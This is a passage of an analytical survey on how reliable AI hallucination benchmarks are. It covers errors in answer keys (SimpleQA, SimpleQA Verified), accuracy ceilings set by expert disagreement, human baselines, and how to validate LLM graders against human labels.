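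Annotators may also apply a more lenient standard than the benchmark's definition, which counts a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that people tend to accept a summary when most of its sentences are right. In four benchmarks, they found that five language models all flagged at least one sentence in between 2% and 40% of the summaries people had labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. A reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the source documents and found 61 unfaithful. Annotators who share this habit would all approve the same faulty summary.

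### SimpleQA Verified

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. It reports wrong reference answers and heavy repetition in the original, including 119 similar questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. Dates and people's names made up 57% of the answers, so a model that was bad at dates would do badly overall. Some reference answers gave a full date when the question asked only for a month and a year.

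| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording or meaning | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' crawlers | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 |

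To find conflicting sources, Haas and colleagues compared the original links with the answers of several language models that could search the web. They corrected some reference answers and removed 145 questions at this step. That was fewer than one in twenty of all the questions they removed, so they removed most questions for reasons other than errors in the answer key.

The 145 questions were 12% of the 1,218 that remained at that point, about four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures are hard to compare because Haas and colleagues removed questions when sources disagreed, even if the reference answer might have been right, and because their sample was no longer random. When they chose between similar questions in the earlier steps, they favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered "incorrectly", and faulty questions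 are over-represented among those. Estimating how many faults remain would require auditing a new random sample of the final 1,000 questions.

A reference answer can also be too exact. SimpleQA gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, and its grader rejected a reply of 8,333. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365. Adding ranges like this raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

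The ranking of models barely changed between the old set and the new one, with two pairs of adjacent models swapping places. Haas and colleagues give 13 models' F-scores on the new set and the difference from their scores on the old one, so the old ranking can be reconstructed.

| Model | F-score on SimpleQA | Rank | F-score on SimpleQA Verified | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3% | 6 | 28.3% | 7 |
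| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9% | 7 | 33.3% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1% | 10 | 18.7% | 11 |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 11 | 23.4% | 10 |

The other nine models kept their ranks. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.99 and Kendall's tau is 0.95. A high correlation was likely because the new questions are a subset of the old ones and the same model graded both sets. Repetition and errors in the original did not distort its ranking much, but the correlation is not evidence that either version measures hallucination well.

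The selection of hard questions may explain part of the change in scores. Three models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, did significantly worse on the new set. Mistakes by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a third model guided the selection. Questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong may well be hard for its successors, the two Claude 4 models, too. However, the third model's successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost only 1.4 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

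### Re-adjudication with explanations from models

A language model can check every item in a benchmark cheaply, so people need to review only the items where it disagrees with the key. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports that this method found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in existing datasets. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was a human error over two thirds of the time. People still have to adjudicate the disagreements because the remaining labels were not human errors.

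In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two sets of machine-written news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Human annotators had previously judged whether each summary was consistent with its article. Atasoy and colleagues then gave each article and summary to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and required each model to explain its judgement and quote the first unsupported phrase it found, if any.

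If the two models and the original label did not all agree, two of the paper's authors adjudicated the summary. They saw the original label and both models' explanations, and judged the summary by their own understanding of hallucination. They first worked separately, agreeing on 88% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 83% of the SummEval ones, then discussed the rest. They reviewed all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C but only the first 100 of 242 in SummEval, and Atasoy and colleagues assumed the other 142 would have turned out the same way.

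| | QAGS-C before | QAGS-C after | SummEval before | SummEval after (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree with the label | 82.6% | 88.9% | 84.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini agrees with the label | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agrees with the label | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The estimates for SummEval cannot all be right. Whenever both models agree with the label, each model agrees with it individually, so the first row can never exceed either of the other two. The results for the conflicts the adjudicators reviewed are more reliable. According to the published breakdown, they overturned the original label in 22 of the 41 QAGS-C conflicts and 78 of the 100 SummEval conflicts. In 72 of these 100 overturned labels across the two datasets, the label changed from consistent to hallucinated, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotators overlook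 errors in single sentences.

The explanations may have swayed the adjudicators. The adjudicators saw a reason from each model, often citing a specific phrase, but no argument for the original annotators' label. Someone who has just read a plausible criticism of a phrase may judge it more harshly. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations can influence decisions. Since both adjudicators saw them from the start, the study cannot separate real errors in the key from the effect of persuasion.

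The rule for breaking ties also favoured the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after their discussion, a vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators decided the final label. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their label won. The shift in labels towards the models is therefore unsurprising, although the adjudicators' high initial agreement suggests that the vote decided few cases.

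Like the SimpleQA audit, the study could also have missed wrong labels, because nobody reviewed the 194 QAGS-C and 1,358 SummEval summaries on which both models agreed with the original label.

Adjudicators can record a judgement before they see any explanation. Cecil and Freedman's medical professionals did this, and could revise their judgement after reading comments from the earlier annotators and GPT-5. At first they found errors in 65% of the passages and none in 22%, and wanted to research the other 12% further. After reading the comments, they found errors in another 20% of the passages. They changed their minds on more than a third of the passages they had first considered correct, mostly because of minor errors, and found errors in nearly all of those they had wanted to research.

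Some of these changes were probably improvements, because a comment can point out an error that a careful reader missed. Cecil and Freedman warn that a convincing but false comment can also mislead. The fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, found errors in 75% of the passages, while the medical professionals found errors in 85% of the same passages. Having to find evidence may have made the fact-checkers harder to persuade, though they also had different expertise. An audit could measure persuasion directly by attaching invented objections to some items known to be correct and counting how often the adjudicators accept them.

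## What human accuracy says about the room left for models

Once adjudicators have separated faulty items from human mistakes, a researcher can estimate how much higher a model could still score. People get tired and misread their sources, so the human baseline can fall below the ceiling set by errors in the answer key, although readers often treat the baseline as the limit. On questions of judgement, disagreement among experts also limits the score.

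The third annotator scored 94.4% on SimpleQA, for example, while a perfect answerer would have scored about 97%. A model could therefore beat the annotator just by reading more carefully.

Human accuracy gives a lower bound on the accuracy ceiling. If people match the answer key on 94% of the items, a perfect answerer should match it at least as often, apart from sampling error. This doesn't hold if people earned some of their points with wrong answers that the key lists as correct.

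### Correcting a score for errors in the key

Suppose that a share e of the reference answers is wrong. On the sound items, which make up the remaining 1 − e, the model is right with probability a, its true accuracy. On the faulty items, it earns a point only if its answer matches the wrong reference answer, which happens with probability q. The observed score s is therefore

s = a(1 − e) + eq

Solving for the true accuracy gives

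a = (s − eq) / (1 − e)

A perfect answerer has an a of 1. If q is the same for the perfect answerer and the model, then

ceiling = 1 − e + eq

headroom = ceiling − s = (1 − a)(1 − e)

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, though they cite no source for the figure. If 3% of the items are faulty and the model never matches a wrong reference answer, its true accuracy is 0.951 / 0.97, or 98.0%. The ceiling is 97% and the headroom is 1.9 points. Other plausible values of e and q change the result considerably:

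| Faulty items (e) | Chance of matching a wrong key (q) | Ceiling | True accuracy (a) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 3.0 points |
| 3% | 0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 1.9 points |
| 4% | 0% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 0.9 points |
| 3% | 50% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 3.4 points |

The values 1.9% and 4% are the ends of the interval from the SimpleQA audit. The last row matters because many of the faulty questions had two defensible answers, and a model that picks one at random will match the key half the time.

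Near the ceiling, errors in the benchmark may account for most of the answers that the grader marks wrong. If e is 3% and q is zero, 3 of the model's 4.9 points of error come from the key and 1.9 from the model. If a new version of the model scored 96.1%, its marked errors would fall by a fifth, but its real errors by more than half.

The grader can lower the ceiling further. In the audit, it rejected 15 of 959 answers that it should have accepted. If it wrongly rejected a perfect answerer's responses at the same rate, the ceiling would be about 95.5%, leaving GPT-5 Thinking almost no room to improve. This estimate may be too low, because a grader can treat a model's full sentences differently from an annotator's short notes.

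### Scores above the expected ceiling

If a model never matched a wrong reference answer, it could exceed 1 − e only by chance. A higher score implies that it matched at least some of them:

q ≥ [s − (1 − e)] / e

For example, a model that scores 99% on a benchmark with 3% faulty items must have matched the key on at least two thirds of those items. It may have been trained on the web page that misled the annotators, or it may have memorised the published answer key. The items may also be ambiguous rather than plainly wrong, or the audit may have overestimated e.

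The researcher can check the model's answers to the items that the audit found faulty. If the model gives a wrong reference answer that appears only in the benchmark, it has probably memorised the answer key. If a popular web page contains the same mistake, the model may have learned it there, and the researcher cannot tell from the score which explanation is right.

The same check applies when an audit may have missed errors. If hidden errors raised SimpleQA's true error rate to 6%, GPT-5 Thinking's 95.1% would be above the expected 94%, and the model would have matched the key on at least 18% of the faulty items. This is plausible for a model that searches the web, since most of the annotators' sources are on Wikipedia.

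### When experts disagree

Some items have no indisputable answer. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a sentence in a summary goes beyond its source or draws a fair inference from it. The reference answer is then one expert's opinion or the majority opinion of several.

Suppose that each expert independently says yes to a yes/no item with probability p. Two experts both say yes with probability p² and both say no with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability

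p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.82 when p is 0.9 and 0.58 when p is 0.7.

A model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. If most experts would answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes matches a single expert with probability p, the share of experts who would say yes. It matches a majority vote even more often, because the vote evens out individual differences.

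| p | Two experts agree | An expert matches the majority of five others | "Yes" matches one expert | "Yes" matches the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 89% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 63% | 70% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 54% | 60% | 68% |

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which experts agree with each other, as Richie, Grover and Tsui concluded from simulations in 2022. If two experts agree on a share A of yes/no items, the ceiling on a model's accuracy against a single expert's answers lies between A and [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2. The ceiling is at the upper end if every item is equally contentious, and at the lower end if experts are unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest.

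In Cecil and Freedman's study, for instance, pairs of medical professionals agreed 81% of the time. If they had only two verdicts to choose from, the accuracy ceiling for a model scored against one professional's verdict would be between 81% and 89%. For the fact-checkers, who agreed 67% of the time, it would be between 67% and 79%. The passages were unusually contentious, so the ceiling should be higher for ordinary ones.

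SimpleQA needs no separate allowance for disagreement, because the audit already counted ambiguous questions as faulty items.

### Separating clear items from contested ones

Overall accuracy can hide a large gap between a model and experts if many items are contested. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* with 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each image for nine findings, and their majority vote was the answer key. The researchers compared the answers of three other radiologists and several AI models with this key.

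A further radiologist was expected to match the majority label about as often as the original five had, so the expected accuracy was 60% on images where the five had split three to two. Three further radiologists averaged 63% on those images and 95% on images the five had labelled unanimously.

The results for one finding, whether the image showed a support device such as a tube or pacemaker, were as follows:

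| Vote of the original five | Images | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

Google's Gemini 3 was 5 points behind the radiologists on the most contested images and 26 points behind on the clear ones. A benchmark with only the most contested images would have made the model look almost as good as the radiologists.

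Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and the number of items for each level of agreement. They also warn against judging a model by its overall score alone if that score is below 80% on a two-option task. Splitting items by agreement can leave too few at a given level. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3's F1 score, which measures how well it finds the positive cases, was 35 points below the radiologists' on the unanimous images, but only about six of those 162 images were positive.

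They also argue that when 60% of experts support the majority label, the expected accuracy is 60% for both people and machines. This holds for a model that answers as a typical expert would, but a model that has learned to predict the majority label can score higher, as the calculations for p = 0.6 and p = 0.7 show.

### How few annotators distort the ceiling

To estimate the limit from disagreement, a researcher needs to know how experts in general would vote on each item, but usually has only a few votes. Suppose that 80% of all experts would choose the same answer. No model can then match a randomly chosen expert more than 80% of the time, so at least 20% of its answers will be marked wrong. If only three experts label each item, they agree unanimously 52% of the time and split two to one otherwise. The largest share of the votes is then 84% on average, so the researcher would estimate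 the unavoidable error at 16% instead of 20%.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much such choices matter. The main data came from GoEmotions, a collection of short texts, each labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators. With seven categories, a public classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. The unavoidable error was 25.8% when estimated from the raw votes, which leaves 13 points for improvement. Correcting for the small number of votes raised the estimate to 39.1%, which leaves no room for improvement.

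Some of the disagreement may also come from careless annotators, and a better model need not reproduce their mistakes. Inoshita estimated that between 38% and 103% of the classifier's error was unavoidable, depending on how the noise and missing votes were handled. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign of a problem with the estimate, not as superhuman performance. The only conclusion that held in all the checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

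Emotions are more subjective than most claims in a hallucination benchmark, so the 33% does not apply to such benchmarks, but estimating disagreement from three votes is difficult there too. Before claiming that a model has reached the limit of expert agreement, researchers should collect more votes on a sample of items and report the range of estimates.

### Saturation and the case for a harder test

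A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the ceiling that it can no longer separate them. Fan and colleagues consider SimpleQA largely saturated for models with web search, citing scores of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported their argument as the broader claim that existing tests barely differentiate between models.

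The broader claim of saturation does not hold for closed-book tests, in which models answer from memory. When Wei and colleagues tested eight models this way on SimpleQA in 2024, accuracy ranged from 5.1% to 42.7%. Haas and colleagues designed SimpleQA Verified for use without tools, and the models they tested in 2025 were still far from the ceiling. Questions that are too easy for models with tools can still be hard enough to test models without them, so a report of saturation has to state which tools the models had.

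Fan and colleagues attribute the saturation to the format, because a question with one short, indisputable answer is easy for a model that can search for it. They report similar results for LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on it, even without web search.

The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. The grader opens the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. In programming, where citations are rare, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it uses a package or function that does not exist.

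| Model | Average hallucination rate without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

HalluHard clearly separates models that would be hard to tell apart on SimpleQA with search. But models can't improve by the full 30.2 percentage points, because even a perfect model's measured rate would equal the share of sound claims that the grader wrongly flags. That share may be well above zero. On more than 120 claims about research papers, the grader agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

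Some of the failures also come from the tools. On the research questions, web search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. A tool that could open PDFs might lower the share with unsupported content further without any change to the model.

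Another way to keep a test difficult is to select the tasks that models fail. *HalluWorld* (2026) reports results for a subset of 12 task settings. In each setting, at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time. The seven best models on this subset still had average hallucination rates of 15.5% to 20.0%. Because the selection guaranteed that several models would do badly, these rates are weak evidence of how models perform on the rest of the benchmark.

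*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies that use a benchmark to show that they comply with regulations should have to disclose whether it is saturated, how old it is, how difficult its items are and whether anyone has tested for leaks into the training data. They would not have to publish the questions still in use, which could then leak into later training data.

### Reading human and model scores together

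Human and model scores are more informative together than separately, provided that both answered under similar conditions.

| | Model scores high | Model scores low |
|---|---|---|
| **People score high** | The items are answerable, and the test has little room left | The items are answerable, and the model has room to improve |
| **People score low** | The model knows more than these people, or has matched errors in the key | The items are hard, the key is faulty, or the answer cannot be worked out from the information provided |

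When humans and models both score high, the answer key is probably sound, but the model may still hallucinate on other tasks. For example, GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with search but had a hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard without search.

A high human score alongside a low model score is the best evidence that a model can improve. Since people could match the answer key, errors in the key cannot explain most of the model's failures.

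If people score low and the model scores high, the model may have more knowledge, as on a closed-book trivia test. It may also have memorised the answers, or the people may have been careless. Auditing the items where only the model matched the answer key would help tell these explanations apart.

Low scores for both humans and models are the hardest to interpret. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives an example from web design. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and measures which one leads to more purchases or sign-ups. Dooskin's employer, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of such tests. For the report, 15 practitioners with at least two years of experience tried to pick the winners of 50 past tests from screenshots. Each version had won half of the tests, so guessing would give 50%.

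The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Even the answers they felt confident about were right 49.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did little better. On 150 tests with statistically significant results, its agreement with the real winners was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The practitioners nevertheless agreed with one another (kappa = 0.53). If they chose the two versions about equally often, any two of them gave the same answer on roughly three quarters of the tests. Anyone using their majority vote as the answer key would have concluded that the task was fairly easy and that experts were good at it. Dooskin suggests that they shared folk wisdom about what works on a web page. By the formula for correlated answers, the 15 experts were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

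The answer key was probably sound, because it recorded the results of real experiments. The likely explanation for the low accuracy is that a screenshot does not contain enough information to predict what visitors will do. Dooskin calls chance the practical human ceiling on this task, but that ceiling applies only to people who see nothing except the screenshots. Anyone with the visitor data could name almost every winner. The sample was also small, and the reported interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 38% to 59%, so the practitioners may have had a little skill. Dooskin labels the result exploratory.

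When both people and models score low on a hallucination benchmark, the next step is to give a few people better conditions, such as more time and access to specialist sources. If their accuracy rises to 95%, the items were hard but sound. If it stays low, a reviewer should look for errors in the answer key and for questions that nobody can answer from the available sources.

### Open-book people and closed-book models

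The annotator who scored 94.4% on SimpleQA could search the web, while the best model in the same paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 42.7% from memory. Web search probably explains most of this 52-point gap. GPT-4o scored 38.2% from memory, and GPT-4o Search Preview, which searches the web, later scored 90%. This difference is also 52 points, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

An open-book human baseline helps someone choose between a web search and the model, but it isn't a fair comparison of knowledge or care. It also doesn't show how much a closed-book model could improve. The answer key allows a score of up to about 97%, but no one knows whether a model could store enough obscure facts to reach it.

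When both have search, GPT-5 Thinking scores 95.1% and the annotator scores 94.4%. This 0.7-point difference is smaller than the annotator's margin of error of 1.4 points. Counting the 15 correct answers that the grader rejected raises the annotator's score to 95.9%, above the model's, though the model's score may need a similar correction.

The selection of questions also favoured people, widening the gap between them and the models of the time. Two annotators had to agree on every answer, so a third was likely to find it as well. The question writers had to discard any question that all four OpenAI models they consulted had answered correctly.

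TruthfulQA's human baseline has the same mismatch, because the models that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 had to answer from memory. The best of them was OpenAI's GPT-3 when instructed to be truthful.

| | Human participant | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 94% | 58% |
| True and informative answers | 87% | 21% |

The gap is 36 points on the first measure and widens to 66 on the second because many of GPT-3's true answers were evasions such as "I have no comment". So if a benchmark allows abstention, the apparent room for improvement depends on whether it counts evasions as successes.

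Lin and colleagues had also removed questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, but this explains little of the gap. On the 380 questions they had not tested on GPT-3 beforehand, its average truth score with the same instruction was 0.595, compared with 0.586 on all 817. WebGPT, a later version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, did better than the other models but remained well below the participant, so internet access explains at most part of the gap.

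A careful person could probably have scored higher than 94%, since Lin and colleagues suspected that the outsider who got that score had made mistakes. They suspected the same of another outsider, who, in a separate check, chose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7% of them.

### Claims of superhuman performance

A model is often called superhuman when it scores above a human baseline. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined this claim for tests of language understanding. They compared eight popular benchmarks and found that the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six. They then looked at how the makers of two of the benchmarks, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, had measured human performance.

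On most of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, people answered only a small part of the test that the systems took. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, or 3% of the test. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about 6 points, so the system's 3.4-point lead does not show that it was better.

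Pay ranged from 3.60 to 23.75 US dollars an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to poor human scores on some tasks. They also found errors in the answer keys. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true", so a person who reads the passage correctly is marked wrong. A system trained on similar items can learn accidental patterns in the key and match it without good evidence, which raises q for the system but not for people.

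The first version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, took one worker's answer to each question as the human prediction and compared it with other workers' answers. The resulting human score measures how often people agree. As the calculations for yes/no items show, a system that learns to give the most common answer can beat that score without understanding the passages any better than the workers do.

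These objections concern specialised systems from before 2023. Language models have since become much stronger, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that they exceed average human accuracy on so many benchmarks that some researchers fear running out of hard tasks. This makes many of the claims more plausible, but beating the human average does not show that a model is better than the best people. Declerck and colleagues point out that IBM's systems had to play against champions in chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

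Reporting standards have begun to address the measurement problems. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the uncertainty of the human score and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers must also justify summarizing the two sets of results differently, such as by using a majority vote for people and an average for the model. Readers could then spot a comparison like the one on BoolQ.

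Even in a fair comparison, a model cannot show a large lead over people who already score close to the ceiling. On SimpleQA with search, a perfect model would score about 97%, less than 3 points above the annotator. A benchmark meant to test for superhuman accuracy needs an answer key with far fewer errors, or questions that capable people with good tools still often get wrong.

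## Checking the automatic grader against human judgement

A benchmark with an accurate answer key can still rank models wrongly if its grader misjudges their responses. The SimpleQA audit tested the grader only on answers that a person had written. To check the grader on models, people must read the models' responses and label the ones that contain a hallucination. The agreement between these human labels and the grader's labels is the benchmark's criterion validity.

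### Collecting the labels

1. Draw a random sample of items and take every model's response to each one, so that no model gets easier items than another.
2. Remove the models' names and the grader's verdicts, then shuffle the responses.
3. Give two people the same written rules and have them label the responses separately.
4. Measure how often they agree, then have a third person settle the disagreements.
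5. Compare the final labels with the grader's verdicts, first for each response and then as a hallucination rate for each model.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, used much of this design. They drew 300 questions from three public question sets and collected answers from three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One annotator labelled all 900 answers and a second labelled 300 of them independently. The researchers left disagreements unresolved and used the first annotator's labels as the standard.

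The two annotators agreed on 271 of the 300 answers, or 90.3%. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two people, corrects this figure for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each labelled a random 45% of the answers as hallucinated would agree about half the time. Kappa is therefore about (0.903 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.81.

The written rules matter most for borderline answers. Valjakka and colleagues wanted to measure factual correctness, and their rules include these examples for a question about the capital of France:

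| Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris, the capital of France" | Sound | The added detail is true |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | Hallucinated | The added detail is false |
| "Lyon" | Hallucinated | It contradicts the reference answer |
| "I am not sure" | Sound | It makes no false claim |

A benchmark that counts abstentions separately needs a third label for the last answer.

### How grader errors change a ranking

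A grader can miss hallucinations and it can flag sound responses. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of hallucinated responses that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of sound responses that it flags. If a model's true hallucination rate is h, the grader reports

reported rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for accuracy. In an invented example, a grader with a sensitivity of 80% tests two models:

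| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 10% | 14% |
| Reported rate if f is 5% for both models | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Reported rate if f is 10% for A and 5% for B | 17.0% | 15.5% |

When the grader has the same error rates on both models, the reported hallucination rates are too high but the models are ranked correctly. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3 because it is multiplied by s − f, where s is the share of hallucinated responses the grader flags and f is the share of sound responses it wrongly flags. When f is twice as high for Model A as for the other model, Model A is ranked worse even though it hallucinates less.

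Comparing individual responses would hardly reveal the problem, because the grader's overall agreement with people falls only from 93% to 91% if both models answer the same number of items.

Comparing only the models' hallucination rates is not enough either, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The graders that Valjakka and colleagues tested included BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is in meaning to the reference answer. It mislabelled 101 of Llama's 300 answers, but because it flagged 50 sound answers and missed 51 hallucinated ones, its estimate of Llama's hallucination rate was only 0.3 percentage points too low. For Gemma, the errors did not cancel out, and the estimate was 11.7 points too high.

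A researcher who knows s and f can correct the reported rate:

h = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's two error rates on a set of responses that both people and the grader have labelled. The margin of error then has to account for random variation in that set as well as in the benchmark.

The correction restores the true ranking only if we estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model. With Model A's own f of 10%, its 17% becomes (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), which is the true 10%. Pooling the two models' responses gives an f of about 7.6% for both. The corrected rates are then 13% for A and 11% for B, which still puts the models in the wrong order.

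Estimating separate error rates for each model requires many labels. Telling a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 10%, at 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold, takes about 430 sound responses from each model, which means labelling about 500 responses per model. Sensitivity is harder to estimate when hallucinations are rare. A sample of 100 responses from Model A would contain about ten hallucinations, and a grader that caught eight of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 49% to 94%.

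### Graders that reversed the order of three models

Valjakka and colleagues compared their human labels with several kinds of automatic grader. ROUGE-L measures how many words the graded answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. An entailment model estimates whether the reference answer implies the graded answer. The other graders were language models given different definitions of hallucination. The reference-only definition counts any claim that the reference answer does not support, while the factual definition counts only claims that are false or contradict the reference answer.

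The following hallucination rates and levels of agreement come from the published error counts:

| Grader | Agreement with the annotator | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual | 87.6% | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 86.3% | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 71.3% | 30.3% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual | 68.2% | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |
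| GPT-5.4, reference-only | 57.2% | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| Entailment model | 47.3% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

ROUGE-L and Llama-3-8B ranked the three models in the opposite order from the annotator. Yet they agreed with the annotator on more individual answers than the last two graders, which ranked the models in the same order as the annotator. The entailment model may have matched that order by chance, since its three rates are within one point of each other.

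The human ranking is uncertain because it is based on 300 answers per model. The margin of error on a difference between two models is about 8 points if their answers are independent, so Llama and Gemma could be in the wrong order. The 13-point gap between Gemma and Mistral is clearer, but ROUGE-L and Llama-3-8B reversed the order of those two models too.

ROUGE-L needs a threshold score below which an answer counts as hallucinated. Valjakka and colleagues chose this threshold separately for each model to maximise agreement with the annotator. The threshold was lower for Mistral, whose answers were longer, and ROUGE-L missed 81 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations while wrongly flagging only 12 sound answers. Tuning a grader to agree with people on each model can therefore still distort the comparison between models.

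GPT-5.4's agreement with the annotator depended heavily on the definition of hallucination. Under the reference-only definition, it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator considered sound. A reference answer is often a single name, so almost any full sentence adds something that the reference does not support. Under the factual definition, GPT-5.4's kappa on Mistral's answers rose from 0.02 to 0.62.

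The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, which could have explained the improvement. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each definition. Changing the definition had a much larger effect than adding structure. With the reference-only definition, kappa was 0.41 for the short prompt and 0.31 for the structured one. With the factual definition, it was 0.71 and 0.74.

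Stronger models also need this check. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed fairly well with the annotator even under the reference-only definition, with a kappa of about 0.7 for each model's answers, while GPT-5.4 never exceeded 0.31. Passing a few easy test cases is not enough to validate a grader either. Valjakka and colleagues wrote six to check that graders could follow the factual definition. Llama-3-8B passed all six but then missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations.

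Graders also make more mistakes on long answers. The three best graders disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. If one model writes a sentence and another writes a paragraph, the grader will probably have a different error rate for each. Such a difference reversed the order of the models in the invented example.

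### Summaries on which graders disagree

Faithfulness tests need a grader that can compare a response with a whole document. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, publishes a leaderboard for which models summarise short articles and a small model, HHEM, flags hallucinated summaries. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label some of these summaries, choosing articles for which five automatic graders often disagreed about ten models' summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the 660 summaries in the final set.

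On these summaries, the graders of the time did little better than chance. The best, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a grader flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

The way the summaries were selected made low scores likely, because when five graders disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong. Several graders that played no part in the selection also scored close to 50%, which suggests that the summaries were hard to judge. But Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show how graders perform on ordinary summaries.

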